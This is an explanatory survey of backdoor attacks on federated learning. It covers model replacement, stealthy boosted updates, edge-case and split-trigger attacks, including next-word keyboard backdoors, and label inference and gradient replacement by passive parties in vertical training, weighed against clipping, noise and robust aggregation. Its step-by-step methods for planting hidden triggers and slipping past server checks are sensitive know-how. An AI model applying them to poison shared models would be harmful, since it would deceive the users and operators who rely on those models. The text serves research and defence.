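# Backdoor attacks on federated learning by malicious participants, and gradient sparsification as a partial defence

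## What are federated learning and backdoors?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The parties may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each one keeps its own records and sends only numbers computed from them to a coordinator, which uses the numbers to improve a joint model. Google researchers coined the term in 2016. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used the technique for next-word prediction on Android and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri, while other groups have trained models on medical records from several hospitals and financial data from several banks.

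A dishonest participant can send numbers that spoil the joint model or that give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the participant chooses. One proposed defence is gradient sparsification, which discards all but the largest of the exchanged numbers.

The parties exchange different information depending on how the data is divided among them. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold the same features for different samples. For example, every phone stores typed text, but each phone's text comes from a different person. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same samples, as when a bank and a shop hold different data about the same customers.

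### One round of horizontal training

These models are mostly neural networks, which are functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training measures the model's error on some examples (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for each parameter.

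The standard horizontal protocol is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. It runs in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of participants, the clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains that model on its own samples, usually for several steps.
3. Each client sends back its update, the vector of changes it has made to the parameters.
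4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

Write $w_t$ for the parameters at round $t$, $S_t$ for the selected clients, $n_k$ for the number of samples client $k$ holds and $\Delta_k$ for its update. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k$$

where $N$ is the number of samples that the selected clients hold between them and $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses, often 1. Clients with more samples count for more. If three clients hold 100, 100 and 200 samples, the third supplies half of the average. In the simplest version the server learns $n_k$ from the client itself, so a liar can inflate its weight too.

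Federated averaging relies on every client in a round starting from the same parameters $w_t$, because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but had a lower loss on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same ones.

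When a model is trained on phones, each round typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of at least a million, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). A phone may take part only once. When the clients are organisations, there are typically between 2 and 100 of them and most join every round, so one malicious client is a much bigger problem than it would be among millions of phones.

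### Why the server cannot simply check

The server averages whatever updates the clients send, so the natural precaution would be to inspect what goes into them first. It can't inspect the training data, because federated learning is designed to keep that data with the clients. That leaves the updates themselves, but inspecting them presents two difficulties.

Honest clients send different updates because their data are uneven, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens. Some labels are common in one place and absent in another, as with photographs of kangaroos, which clients in Australia have and most others don't. People write the same letter with a different slant, and they finish the same sentence with different words, so identical inputs carry different labels. Some clients also have far more data than others. Bagdasaryan,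 Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, note that honest clients' local models tend to overfit their small datasets, drift away from the joint model and perform poorly on their own; only averaging them produces an accurate model. An odd-looking update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, and a filter strict enough to remove every attacker would probably remove unusual honest clients too.

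The other difficulty is privacy, because an update reveals a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model that has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the user's update can tell which words they typed from its non-zero entries.

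Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask; one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on the mask 40. The server receives 43 and −35, which tell it nothing separately, and adds them to get 8. With many clients, client $u$ sends

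$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v}, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$$

where $x_u$ is its true vector and $p_{u,v}$ the mask it shares with client $v$. All the masks cancel in the total. (The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each $y_u$ looks like pure noise.) Further steps let the server recover the sum when up to a third of the phones drop out, and in the examples that Bonawitz and colleagues work through, the protocol less than doubles the traffic.

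With secure aggregation, the server can tell that somebody typed a word, but not who. It also can't tell the size or direction of any single update, or which client sent a strange one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this makes an attacker's job easier. Any defence that examines clients' updates individually has to give up secure aggregation or find a way around it.

### One step of vertical training

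*Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank and a retailer in the same town that share many customers. The bank has customers' credit histories, and the retailer has their shopping histories. If the bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, it is the active party because it holds the labels, which record who defaulted in the past. The retailer supplies features but sees no labels, which makes it a passive party.

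The two first find their common customers, using a cryptographic matching procedure that doesn't expose the rest of either list. Training then goes as follows, in the general scheme that Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, describe. For a small batch of customers, the retailer feeds the shopping data through its own network and obtains a vector for each customer, the embedding. It sends the embeddings to the bank. The bank computes embeddings from its own features, passes both sets through a further network (the top model), compares the predictions with the true labels and computes the loss. It updates the top model. Then, for each of the retailer's embeddings $H_i$, it sends back the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_i$, which tells the retailer how the loss $\ell$ would change if the numbers in that embedding moved. The retailer turns this into a gradient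 for its own parameters $\theta$ by the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_i}\,\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial \theta}$$

and takes a training step.

The bank never sees what customers bought, and the retailer never sees who defaulted. After training, each party keeps only its own part of the model, so the bank needs a new embedding from the retailer each time it scores a customer. Liu and colleagues cite the Chinese bank WeBank, which builds risk models with an invoice agency, but Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that real deployments remain limited.

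### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

A backdoor makes a model produce an attacker's desired output on inputs the attacker chooses, while the model behaves normally on others. The pattern, phrase or property that activates the backdoor is called the trigger, and in a classifier the attacker's desired output is called the target class. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to a 2017 attack named BadNets. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to the target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any image with the patch to it.

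Two measurements go together. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that get the attacker's output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, define it for a trigger $g$ and target class $y^*$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is a test input with the trigger added and $y$ is the input's true class. The condition on the right matters. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate and entirely clean model would otherwise score 10%, just by classifying the target class correctly. The second measurement is main-task accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker wants both to be high.

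A backdoor keeps accuracy on the main task high, unlike an attack that simply degrades the model as a whole. NIST calls the second kind availability poisoning and observes that routine performance monitoring usually reveals it, because accuracy drops sharply. Availability poisoning also tends to require a large share of the clients. A backdoor is harder to detect because accuracy stays high and the defender doesn't know which inputs to test. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor" interchangeably, but NIST uses "targeted" for attacks on a few particular samples and "backdoor" for those that work on any input with the trigger.

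Triggers can be artificial or semantic. An artificial trigger, such as a patch of pixels or an odd phrase in a text, is something that someone has to insert into the input when the model is in use. A semantic trigger is a property that the input already has. In the examples of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoored classifier labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, imagine a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Ordinary users type those words unprompted and so set off the backdoor themselves. Semantic backdoors are more worrying at scale because the attacker needn't do anything after training.

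### What a dishonest participant can see and change

In data poisoning, an attacker alters only the training samples or their labels, then trains on them as normal. In model poisoning, it manipulates the updates or gradients it sends. Bad data lead to a bad update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, as Avent and colleagues point out. The reverse doesn't obviously hold, because an attacker who chooses its update directly can send vectors that no plausible dataset would produce.

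A malicious client in horizontal training can do either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume it controls its own data, its training procedure and the final values it submits, and can change its approach from round to round. It also sees the full joint model whenever the server selects it. It cannot control how the server combines the updates or what honest clients do, and averaging dilutes its contribution. Lian and colleagues consider it realistic for one attacker to control several clients, through hacked devices, fake identities or colluding organisations.

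Some systems take part of this power away. Daly and colleagues explain that in the newest version of Google's keyboard system, phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware instead of computing gradients themselves. The hardware will decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. A hacked phone could presumably still upload false data, but it would have no update to tamper with.

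A malicious passive party in vertical training sees much less. It has access only to its own features, its own network and the gradients for its own embeddings, not to the labels, the top model or anyone else's embeddings. According to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it may not even know what the model is for, because the active party has no obligation to tell it. In the example, the retailer might never learn that the bank is predicting defaults.

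It does, however, influence the top model directly, because it can send any embedding it likes and nothing averages that embedding with other parties' first. It can therefore place a trigger in the embedding itself, even if no real shopping history could have produced those numbers. It also takes part in every prediction, so it can activate the backdoor whenever it wants. The bank can compare the parties' embeddings and look for anomalies, but Zhao and colleagues note that it can't easily expel a suspect, since losing one party typically means rebuilding the whole system.

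### Norm clipping

Because averaging dilutes a single client's update, a horizontal attacker has a reason to send a very large one. Norm clipping is the simplest answer. The server fixes a limit $M$ and scales down any update whose length (its Euclidean norm, $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$) exceeds it:

$$\Delta_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M\right)}$$

With $M = 2$, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 2 but keeps its direction, and an update of length 1 is unchanged.

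Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, and knew the limit on update length in advance. In most rounds, nine-tenths of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 failed to stop it. In this test, the limit therefore had to be fairly close to the size of honest updates, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer attack might work within the same limit. NIST later concluded that clipping helps to some extent, but usually lowers accuracy and doesn't fully solve the problem.

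Clipping is also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't measure each one's length. The clients would have to clip their own updates and prove cryptographically that they had done so. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

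## How does one client among many plant a backdoor?

The obvious method is data poisoning, in which the client adds mislabelled images to its own training data. When a model is trained on a single pooled dataset, around 50 poisoned samples can be enough to make it misclassify a chosen input. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested this method in a federated system with ten clients, one of them malicious, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. The malicious client added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image it wanted the model to misclassify, but this had no effect on the joint model.

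The server averages the clients' updates, so if ten clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker's change reaches the joint model at a tenth of its size. The other nine train on correct labels, and honest clients continue to do so in later rounds, when the server usually hasn't selected the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who only poisons data has to take part often, and that even then the model learns the backdoor very slowly.

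### Model replacement

An attacker can counteract the averaging by scaling up its update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement, because with the right multiplier the attacker's own model replaces the joint one.

Let $X$ be the model the attacker would like everyone to end up with. It does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. Call the attacker client $a$. Under the averaging rule given earlier, the new joint model equals $X$ if

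$$X = w_t + \eta\left(\frac{n_a}{N}\,\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta_k\right)$$

The attacker controls only its own update $\Delta_a$, so it solves for that:

$$\Delta_a = \frac{N}{\eta\, n_a}\,(X - w_t) \;-\; \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n_a}\,\Delta_k$$

It can't see the other clients' updates and so can't calculate the second term. Late in training it hardly needs to. By then the honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each client's data, they pull in different directions, and their sum comes out near zero. Dropping the term leaves

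$$\Delta_a \approx \gamma\,(X - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{\eta\, n_a}$$

So the attacker trains a backdoored model, takes the difference from the current joint model and multiplies it by $\gamma$.

If the server selects ten clients with equal amounts of data and uses a step size of 1, then $\gamma = 10$. Suppose one parameter is at 2.0 and has to reach 2.3 for the backdoor to work, and the nine honest updates to it add up to 0.02. If the attacker sends the unscaled change of 0.3, the average is 0.032 and the parameter moves only to 2.032. If it sends 3.0, the change scaled by $\gamma$, the average is 0.302 and the parameter moves to 2.302. Scaling is less accurate early in training, when honest updates are larger. If each of the nine honest clients sent an update of 0.2, the parameter would move to 2.48, well past the target.

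The multiplier needn't be exact. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta$ can raise $\gamma$ a little each time it takes part and check whether the backdoor has appeared in the next joint model. In the tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the full multiplier was 100. Smaller values still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones left the main task intact. Large multipliers don't always leave the main task intact, however. In *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which used a multiplier of 110 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, main-task accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack, which a server would notice.

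### The image and next-word experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested replacement on two tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided it unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The dataset has only 30, 21 and 12 such images, respectively, and the attacker held all of the ones used in training. It mixed 20 of them with ordinary images in each batch of 64, so that its model would learn to misclassify these cars while still classifying other images correctly.

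One malicious client taking part in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy. Data poisoning alone failed completely in that setting. When attackers could take part repeatedly, replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. However, the near-perfect accuracy was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three images per backdoor.

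The other task was predicting the next word in posts by some 80,000 Reddit users, each of whom counted as a client, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a particular word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Eight malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. For comparison, the model guesses ordinary next words correctly only about 20% of the time. Data poisoning would need far more malicious clients than replacement to match this result, though the paper gives two figures for how many. Its introduction gives 400 clients, and its results give 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000. A single attacker using replacement could also plant ten such sentences at once, with at least 90% accuracy on each and a loss of less than one percentage point on the main task.

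### Backdoor and stealth in turn

An update ten or a hundred times too long is easy to spot if the server can look at it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore have the attacker build evasion into its training. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the loss on a mix of ordinary and backdoored samples, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how odd the model would look to the server's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The attacker has to know, or guess, what the detector measures.

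Bhagoji and colleagues worked out in more detail how an attacker can avoid detection. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular, unaltered image, which is a weaker goal than a backdoor with a trigger because the error doesn't extend to other images. In their main test, which used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing and shoes, the attacker tried to make the model classify one sandal as a sneaker. The ten clients all had similar data, which makes a strange update easier to notice.

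They imagined a server that checks each update in two ways. It adds the update alone to the joint model and measures the accuracy of the result, and it measures how far the update lies from the others. An attacker that trained only on the sandal and multiplied its update tenfold made the joint model confidently misclassify the sandal within about three rounds. But the update failed the accuracy check every time, because the attacker had trained it on nothing else.

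They next added two terms to the attacker's loss, one for accuracy on ordinary images and one for distance from the average honest update of the previous round, which the attacker can work out. The update now passed the accuracy check in 10 rounds out of 15. To do better they separated the two aims. In each pass over its data, the attacker

1. takes a step that lowers the loss on the sandal,
2. multiplies that step by the boost factor,
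3. takes ten steps that lower the loss on ordinary images and the distance from the honest average.

The attacker repeats these steps until both losses are low, a method the paper calls alternating minimisation. The attacker scales up only the malicious part of its update, and the ten stealth steps then repair most of the damage to ordinary accuracy. The joint model misclassified the sandal with high confidence from about the second or third round, and the attacker's updates were about as far from the honest updates as the honest updates were from each other.

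The attack also worked against a server that used Krum, a rule that adopts only the update closest to its neighbours. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Because Krum doesn't average updates, the attacker needed to boost its own by a factor of only 2.

Bhagoji and colleagues, who use boosting, say that Bagdasaryan and colleagues' replacement method is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answer that boosting makes the joint model lose the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round, and that it doesn't converge on large networks. Having to take part in every round is the more serious limitation for phones, because a phone may be selected only once.

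### Do clipping and a little noise suffice?

Norm clipping limits the large updates that model replacement relies on. If the server shortens every update to a length of at most $M$, an attacker who needs a multiplier of $\gamma$ has to fit its whole backdoor into a change of length $M/\gamma$. It can do this by projected gradient descent, which pulls its model back to a distance of $M/\gamma$ from the joint model whenever training moves it further away. In the digit experiments of Sun and colleagues, with 30 clients per round and a limit of 3, that left the attacker a change of length 0.1. As the previous section described, this limit stopped the attack, but a limit of 5 didn't.

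The looser limit of 5 also worked when the server added a small random number to every parameter after clipping. This weakened the backdoor with little harm to the main task. The method is called "weak" differential privacy. True differential privacy uses the same two steps, but adds enough noise to guarantee that nobody can tell whether a given client took part. Sun and colleagues needed much less noise because they only wanted to weaken the backdoor.

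Their result seems to conflict with that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who had earlier tried clipping and noise on the next-word task with 1,000 clients per round. There the attack still worked if at least 5% of the clients in the round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also ruined the model's ordinary predictions. But clipping did help, since five of their ten sentences no longer fitted with a limit of 15.

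Part of the difference lies in the honest clients' training data. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, honest clients kept correctly labelled examples of the sevens under attack, so their training worked against the backdoor. In the image tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had pictures of green cars. The attack tested by Sun and colleagues also worked less well the more writers' sevens it targeted at once, and much less well when fewer than 1% of the clients were malicious.

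In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used this difference to design an attack. The attacker chooses rare but natural inputs, which they call edge cases. They define a $p$-edge-case set as a set of examples in which every input $x$ has probability $P_X(x) \le p$ under the usual distribution of inputs, for some small $p > 0$. Honest clients seldom hold such inputs, so their training does little to correct the model on them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this when they measured the length of the update each sentence required. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" in the sentence about pasta reduced the length from 53.3 to 26.7.

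The edge cases of Wang and colleagues included

- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, with the label "truck"
- sevens from old Swedish church records, with the label "1"
- admiring tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, with the label "negative".

None of these appear in the standard datasets. The attacker took part once every ten rounds and tried three methods: only poisoning its data, training with projection to stay under the clipping limit, and projection with replacement. The server tried clipping, weak noise, Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, and a geometric median in place of the average.

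Simple data poisoning got past clipping and the geometric median but failed against Krum. With projection and a carefully chosen length, the attacks got past every defence on the list. For the digits, Wang and colleagues used the same writers as the earlier study and set the clipping limit at 2, below the 3 that had been enough in that study. Their network was different, but the comparison suggests that the choice of sevens accounted for much of the attack's success.

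They checked this by giving some of the edge cases, with the right labels, to honest clients. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the edge cases, and considerably weaker when they held nine-tenths. So the two papers mostly agree about the facts. Honest data that contradicts a backdoor helps to erase it, so a sensible attacker picks a backdoor that little honest data contradicts.

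Higher levels of noise stopped the edge-case attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy fell most on correctly labelled images of Southwest planes. Krum had a similar side effect. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest images, it never accepted an update from any of them.

Wang and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that small changes can hold a backdoor. Suppose that a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each of the attacker's inputs would make the network give the wrong answer. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and ordinary image classifiers have plenty of them. The theorem states that one can then alter the weights $W_l$ of a single layer so that the network gives the same wrong answers on the *unaltered* inputs and its old answers on all the ordinary ones, with

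$$\lVert W_l - W_l' \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of inputs under attack, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses to all inputs. It is close to zero when some inputs produce nearly the same response. The proof sets up one linear equation per input. Each equation for an ordinary input requires the change in weights to leave the layer's response the same, and each equation for an edge case requires it to alter the response as the adversarial change would have. If the equations have a solution, the shortest one satisfies the bound.

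Edge cases suit the attacker because the layer already responds to them differently, which keeps $\rho$ large and the required change small. However, the equations are sure to have a solution only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and few real layers are that wide. The theorem makes it plausible that a small update can plant a backdoor, but the experiments are better evidence that it does.

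Other tests suggest that handwritten digits were a favourable case for clipping. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming the main task, but left it at 60 to 70% on Reddit comments. Adding noise lowered these figures slightly further. In 2026 Lian and colleagues tried clipping with light noise against four attackers who used an ordinary patch as the trigger, and the attack success rate was 0.4% on digits and 71% on CIFAR-10. Clipping and weak noise therefore seem to make a backdoor harder to plant, but to suffice only on easy tasks or against backdoors that honest clients' data contradict.

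### Splitting the trigger among several clients

An attacker that controls several clients can have them all train on the same trigger, but Xie and colleagues proposed giving each client a piece of it instead. In their image tests, the full trigger was four short bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious clients added one of the bars to some of its training images and changed those images' labels to the target class. No client trained on all four bars together, but the attacker used all four to exploit the finished model.

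Xie and colleagues compared this distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, with a single attacker who used the full trigger. On handwritten digits, the four DBA clients each sent one scaled-up update, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the backdoor still worked 89% of the time with DBA and 21% with the single attacker. DBA also did better against two defences that screen for unusual or suspiciously similar updates. Against one of them, FoolsGold, DBA's success rate on digits in round 30 was 91.55%, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker. They also found that a client training on a small piece of the trigger sends an update closer to the honest ones.

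The comparison is flawed because, although Xie and colleagues matched the number of altered pixels, the split trigger had four attackers and four malicious updates while the full trigger had one of each. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with the full trigger when used by the same attackers.

They then ran the missing comparison in 875 training runs with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. The attack came from one client using the full trigger, four clients each using the full trigger, or four clients each using one piece of it. Going from one attacker to four with the full trigger raised the attack success rate in every run of the main experiment, by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers changed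 the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when attackers in both four-client setups had the same chance to tune their training.

They also repeated the scaled-up version of the original attack on CIFAR-10, with 100 rounds of honest training afterwards:

| Attackers | Trigger each one uses | Attack success rate after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One client, one update | Full | Baseline |
| Four clients, one update each | One piece | 8.5 points above baseline |
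| Four clients, one update each | Full | 22.8 points above baseline |
| One client, four updates | Full | Within 6.1 points of four clients with the full trigger |

The second row reproduces the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported, but the third shows that the attackers would have done better without splitting the trigger. Most of the benefit came from sending four malicious updates, regardless of who sent them.

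Splitting the trigger mostly turns the pieces into triggers in their own right. In models that four clients had trained on separate pieces, the best single piece worked about 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A defender who tests only the full pattern could therefore miss the single-piece triggers, although when Lian and colleagues used a repair method called Neural Cleanse, it weakened the single pieces along with the full trigger.

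The two papers report conflicting results on where to place the pieces. Xie and colleagues found that DBA did badly with one piece in each corner of the image, and suspected that the network couldn't connect pieces so far apart. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Lian and colleagues, splitting worked best with the pieces in the corners. After 100 honest rounds, the corner split beat the full trigger by 16.6 points, while a split with the bars close together lost to it by 9.6. The newer result would make sense if each piece acts as a trigger by itself, because the network wouldn't need to connect them. But the set-ups differ, since the older test used scaled-up updates and the newer one didn't. The corner split also failed in the newer study on small networks for digits and clothing, where it lost to the full trigger by about 63 points. Lian and colleagues suspect that those attackers trained for too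 few passes over their data, but didn't rerun the test with more. The corner result is promising for attackers, but with only five runs per configuration it isn't settled.

### Why backdoors fade

Once the attacker stops taking part, every further update comes from an honest client, and the backdoor usually weakens even if nobody has detected it. The network now trains only on the main task, and training on one task tends to overwrite what a network has learnt from another, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

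How fast a backdoor fades depends largely on whether honest training changes the parameters that hold it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor outlasted the one for green cars, probably because green cars look more like the cars in other participants' data. Among the sentence backdoors, the one that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded sooner than those with rarer triggers, though it still remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The structure of the next-word model also helps the attacker. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for individual words, and a client changes the embeddings only of words that occur in its own text. If few people write the words in the trigger, the attacker's changes to those embeddings persist.

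A backdoor also tends to last longer if the attacker plants it later in training. Early on, the honest clients are all learning the same common patterns, so their updates add up to a large step that wipes out any backdoor already in the model. Later, their updates largely cancel. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

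An attacker can make its backdoor last longer by training with a lower learning rate than honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this to keep the backdoored model close to the joint model, so that later updates disturbed it less. On CIFAR-10, this made backdoor accuracy drop soon after the attack and then rise again without further action by the attacker. Their explanation is that honest clients, taking larger steps, first moved the model out of the small region where the backdoor worked, and that the model later converged to another solution that also contained the backdoor.

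An attacker can also return in later rounds, and Wang and colleagues found that even one who took part very rarely eventually planted the backdoor if training ran long enough. It therefore matters whether a reported success rate was measured during the attack or after it. Of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, twelve never measured what happened once only honest clients remained. In one that did, a 2024 attack with 14 malicious clients, each using a different combination of trigger pieces, still succeeded 99.5% of the time on digits after 120 honest rounds, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, is designed to make the backdoor last by confining it to parameters that honest clients barely change. A later section discusses its implications for sparsification.

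### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Much recent work refines the trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) proposes triggers that take account of what an image shows, instead of the usual corner patch. Lian and colleagues list a structure-aware attack from the same year that uses fractal patterns. Other attacks coordinate several clients more closely. In CoBA (2025), the attackers jointly optimise one trigger and keep their models within set limits. Its reported success rate was above 60% after 100 honest rounds. SATA (2025) has each client associate its own piece of the trigger with the others' pieces, and reached 86.7% after 100 honest rounds in the best of three runs. Both assume that the attacker controls at least a tenth of the clients, which would be difficult in a system of a million phones.

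New attacks now routinely have to contend with clipping. *DOPA* (2025), which needs only one malicious client, was tested against clipping limits of 1.0 and 0.1, and *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is about backdoors in systems that use differential privacy. Plain model replacement has lost some favour. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic, and considers malicious clients more likely to send backdoored updates over many rounds.

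## How does a party without labels plant a backdoor?

The attackers in the previous section could add a picture of a green car to their training data and label it a bird. A passive party in vertical training can't do this, because the active party holds the labels and pairs each one with whatever embedding it receives for that sample. The retailer can alter any customer's shopping data, but not the bank's record of who defaulted.

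A malicious active party could easily plant a backdoor by computing its gradients from false labels and sending them to the other parties, which would train on them as usual. Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, therefore studied the harder case of a malicious passive party. They found that it can sometimes work out the labels from the gradients it receives, and that it can plant a backdoor even when it can't work them out.

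### How a gradient gives away the label

In the simplest form of vertical training, the active party has no trainable layers of its own. Each party's network outputs one score per class, and the active party adds up the parties' scores and turns the totals into probabilities. If the total scores are $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the softmax function gives class $j$ the probability

$$s_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}$$

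The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class $y$:

$$\ell = -\log s_y = -h_y + \log \sum_k e^{h_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $h_j$ is $s_j$. The term $-h_y$ contributes $-1$ when $j$ is the true class and nothing otherwise, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} s_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ s_j & \text{if } j \neq y \end{cases}$$

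Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, the gradient's entry for the true class is negative and the others are positive. Each party's scores add to the total, so every party receives the same gradient.

Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the true class is the second. The gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Only the second entry is negative, so the passive party knows that the label is class two. It can do this for every sample in every batch without having any labelled data or breaking the protocol.

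The attacker can also forge the gradient that a different label would have produced. Adding 1 to the negative entry of the gradient it receives recovers the predicted probabilities, and subtracting 1 from the entry for the target class, say class one, then gives (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). If the attacker trains on this forged gradient for every sample that contains the trigger, its own network learns to raise the score for class one whenever the trigger appears.

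All this depends on the gradient having one entry per class. If the active party adds its own trainable layers on top of the embeddings, the entries of the gradients it sends back no longer correspond to classes, so their signs no longer reveal the labels.

### Gradient replacement

Liu, Yi and Chen also designed an attack that never works out the labels. The attacker needs one sample that it knows belongs to the target class, which they think is usually not too difficult to get, and a set of samples to poison. During training, it

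1. stores the gradient $g$ that the active party returns for the known sample,
2. replaces the gradient for each poisoned sample with $\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is an amplification factor,
3. updates its own network by the chain rule as usual.

Training on the stored gradient would raise the known sample's score for the target class, and the attacker uses the same gradient to raise that score for the poisoned samples. For instance, if the model gives a class-one sample probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). With $\gamma = 10$, the attacker trains on (−4, 3, 1) for the poisoned samples, which strongly raises their score for class one.

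If the active party has trainable layers, however, they train at the same time, using the poisoned samples' true labels. Suppose the attacker pushes the embeddings of some animal photographs towards those of buildings. The top model repeatedly receives these shifted embeddings with the label "animal", so it can learn to classify them as animals, and the backdoor fails. To prevent this, the attacker sends random vectors for the poisoned samples during training, so the top model never receives the shifted embeddings and can't learn to correct for them. Once the model is in use, the attacker sends the shifted embeddings, which the top model is likely to classify as the target class. In the experiments the random vectors had a variance of only one millionth, so they were in effect blank.

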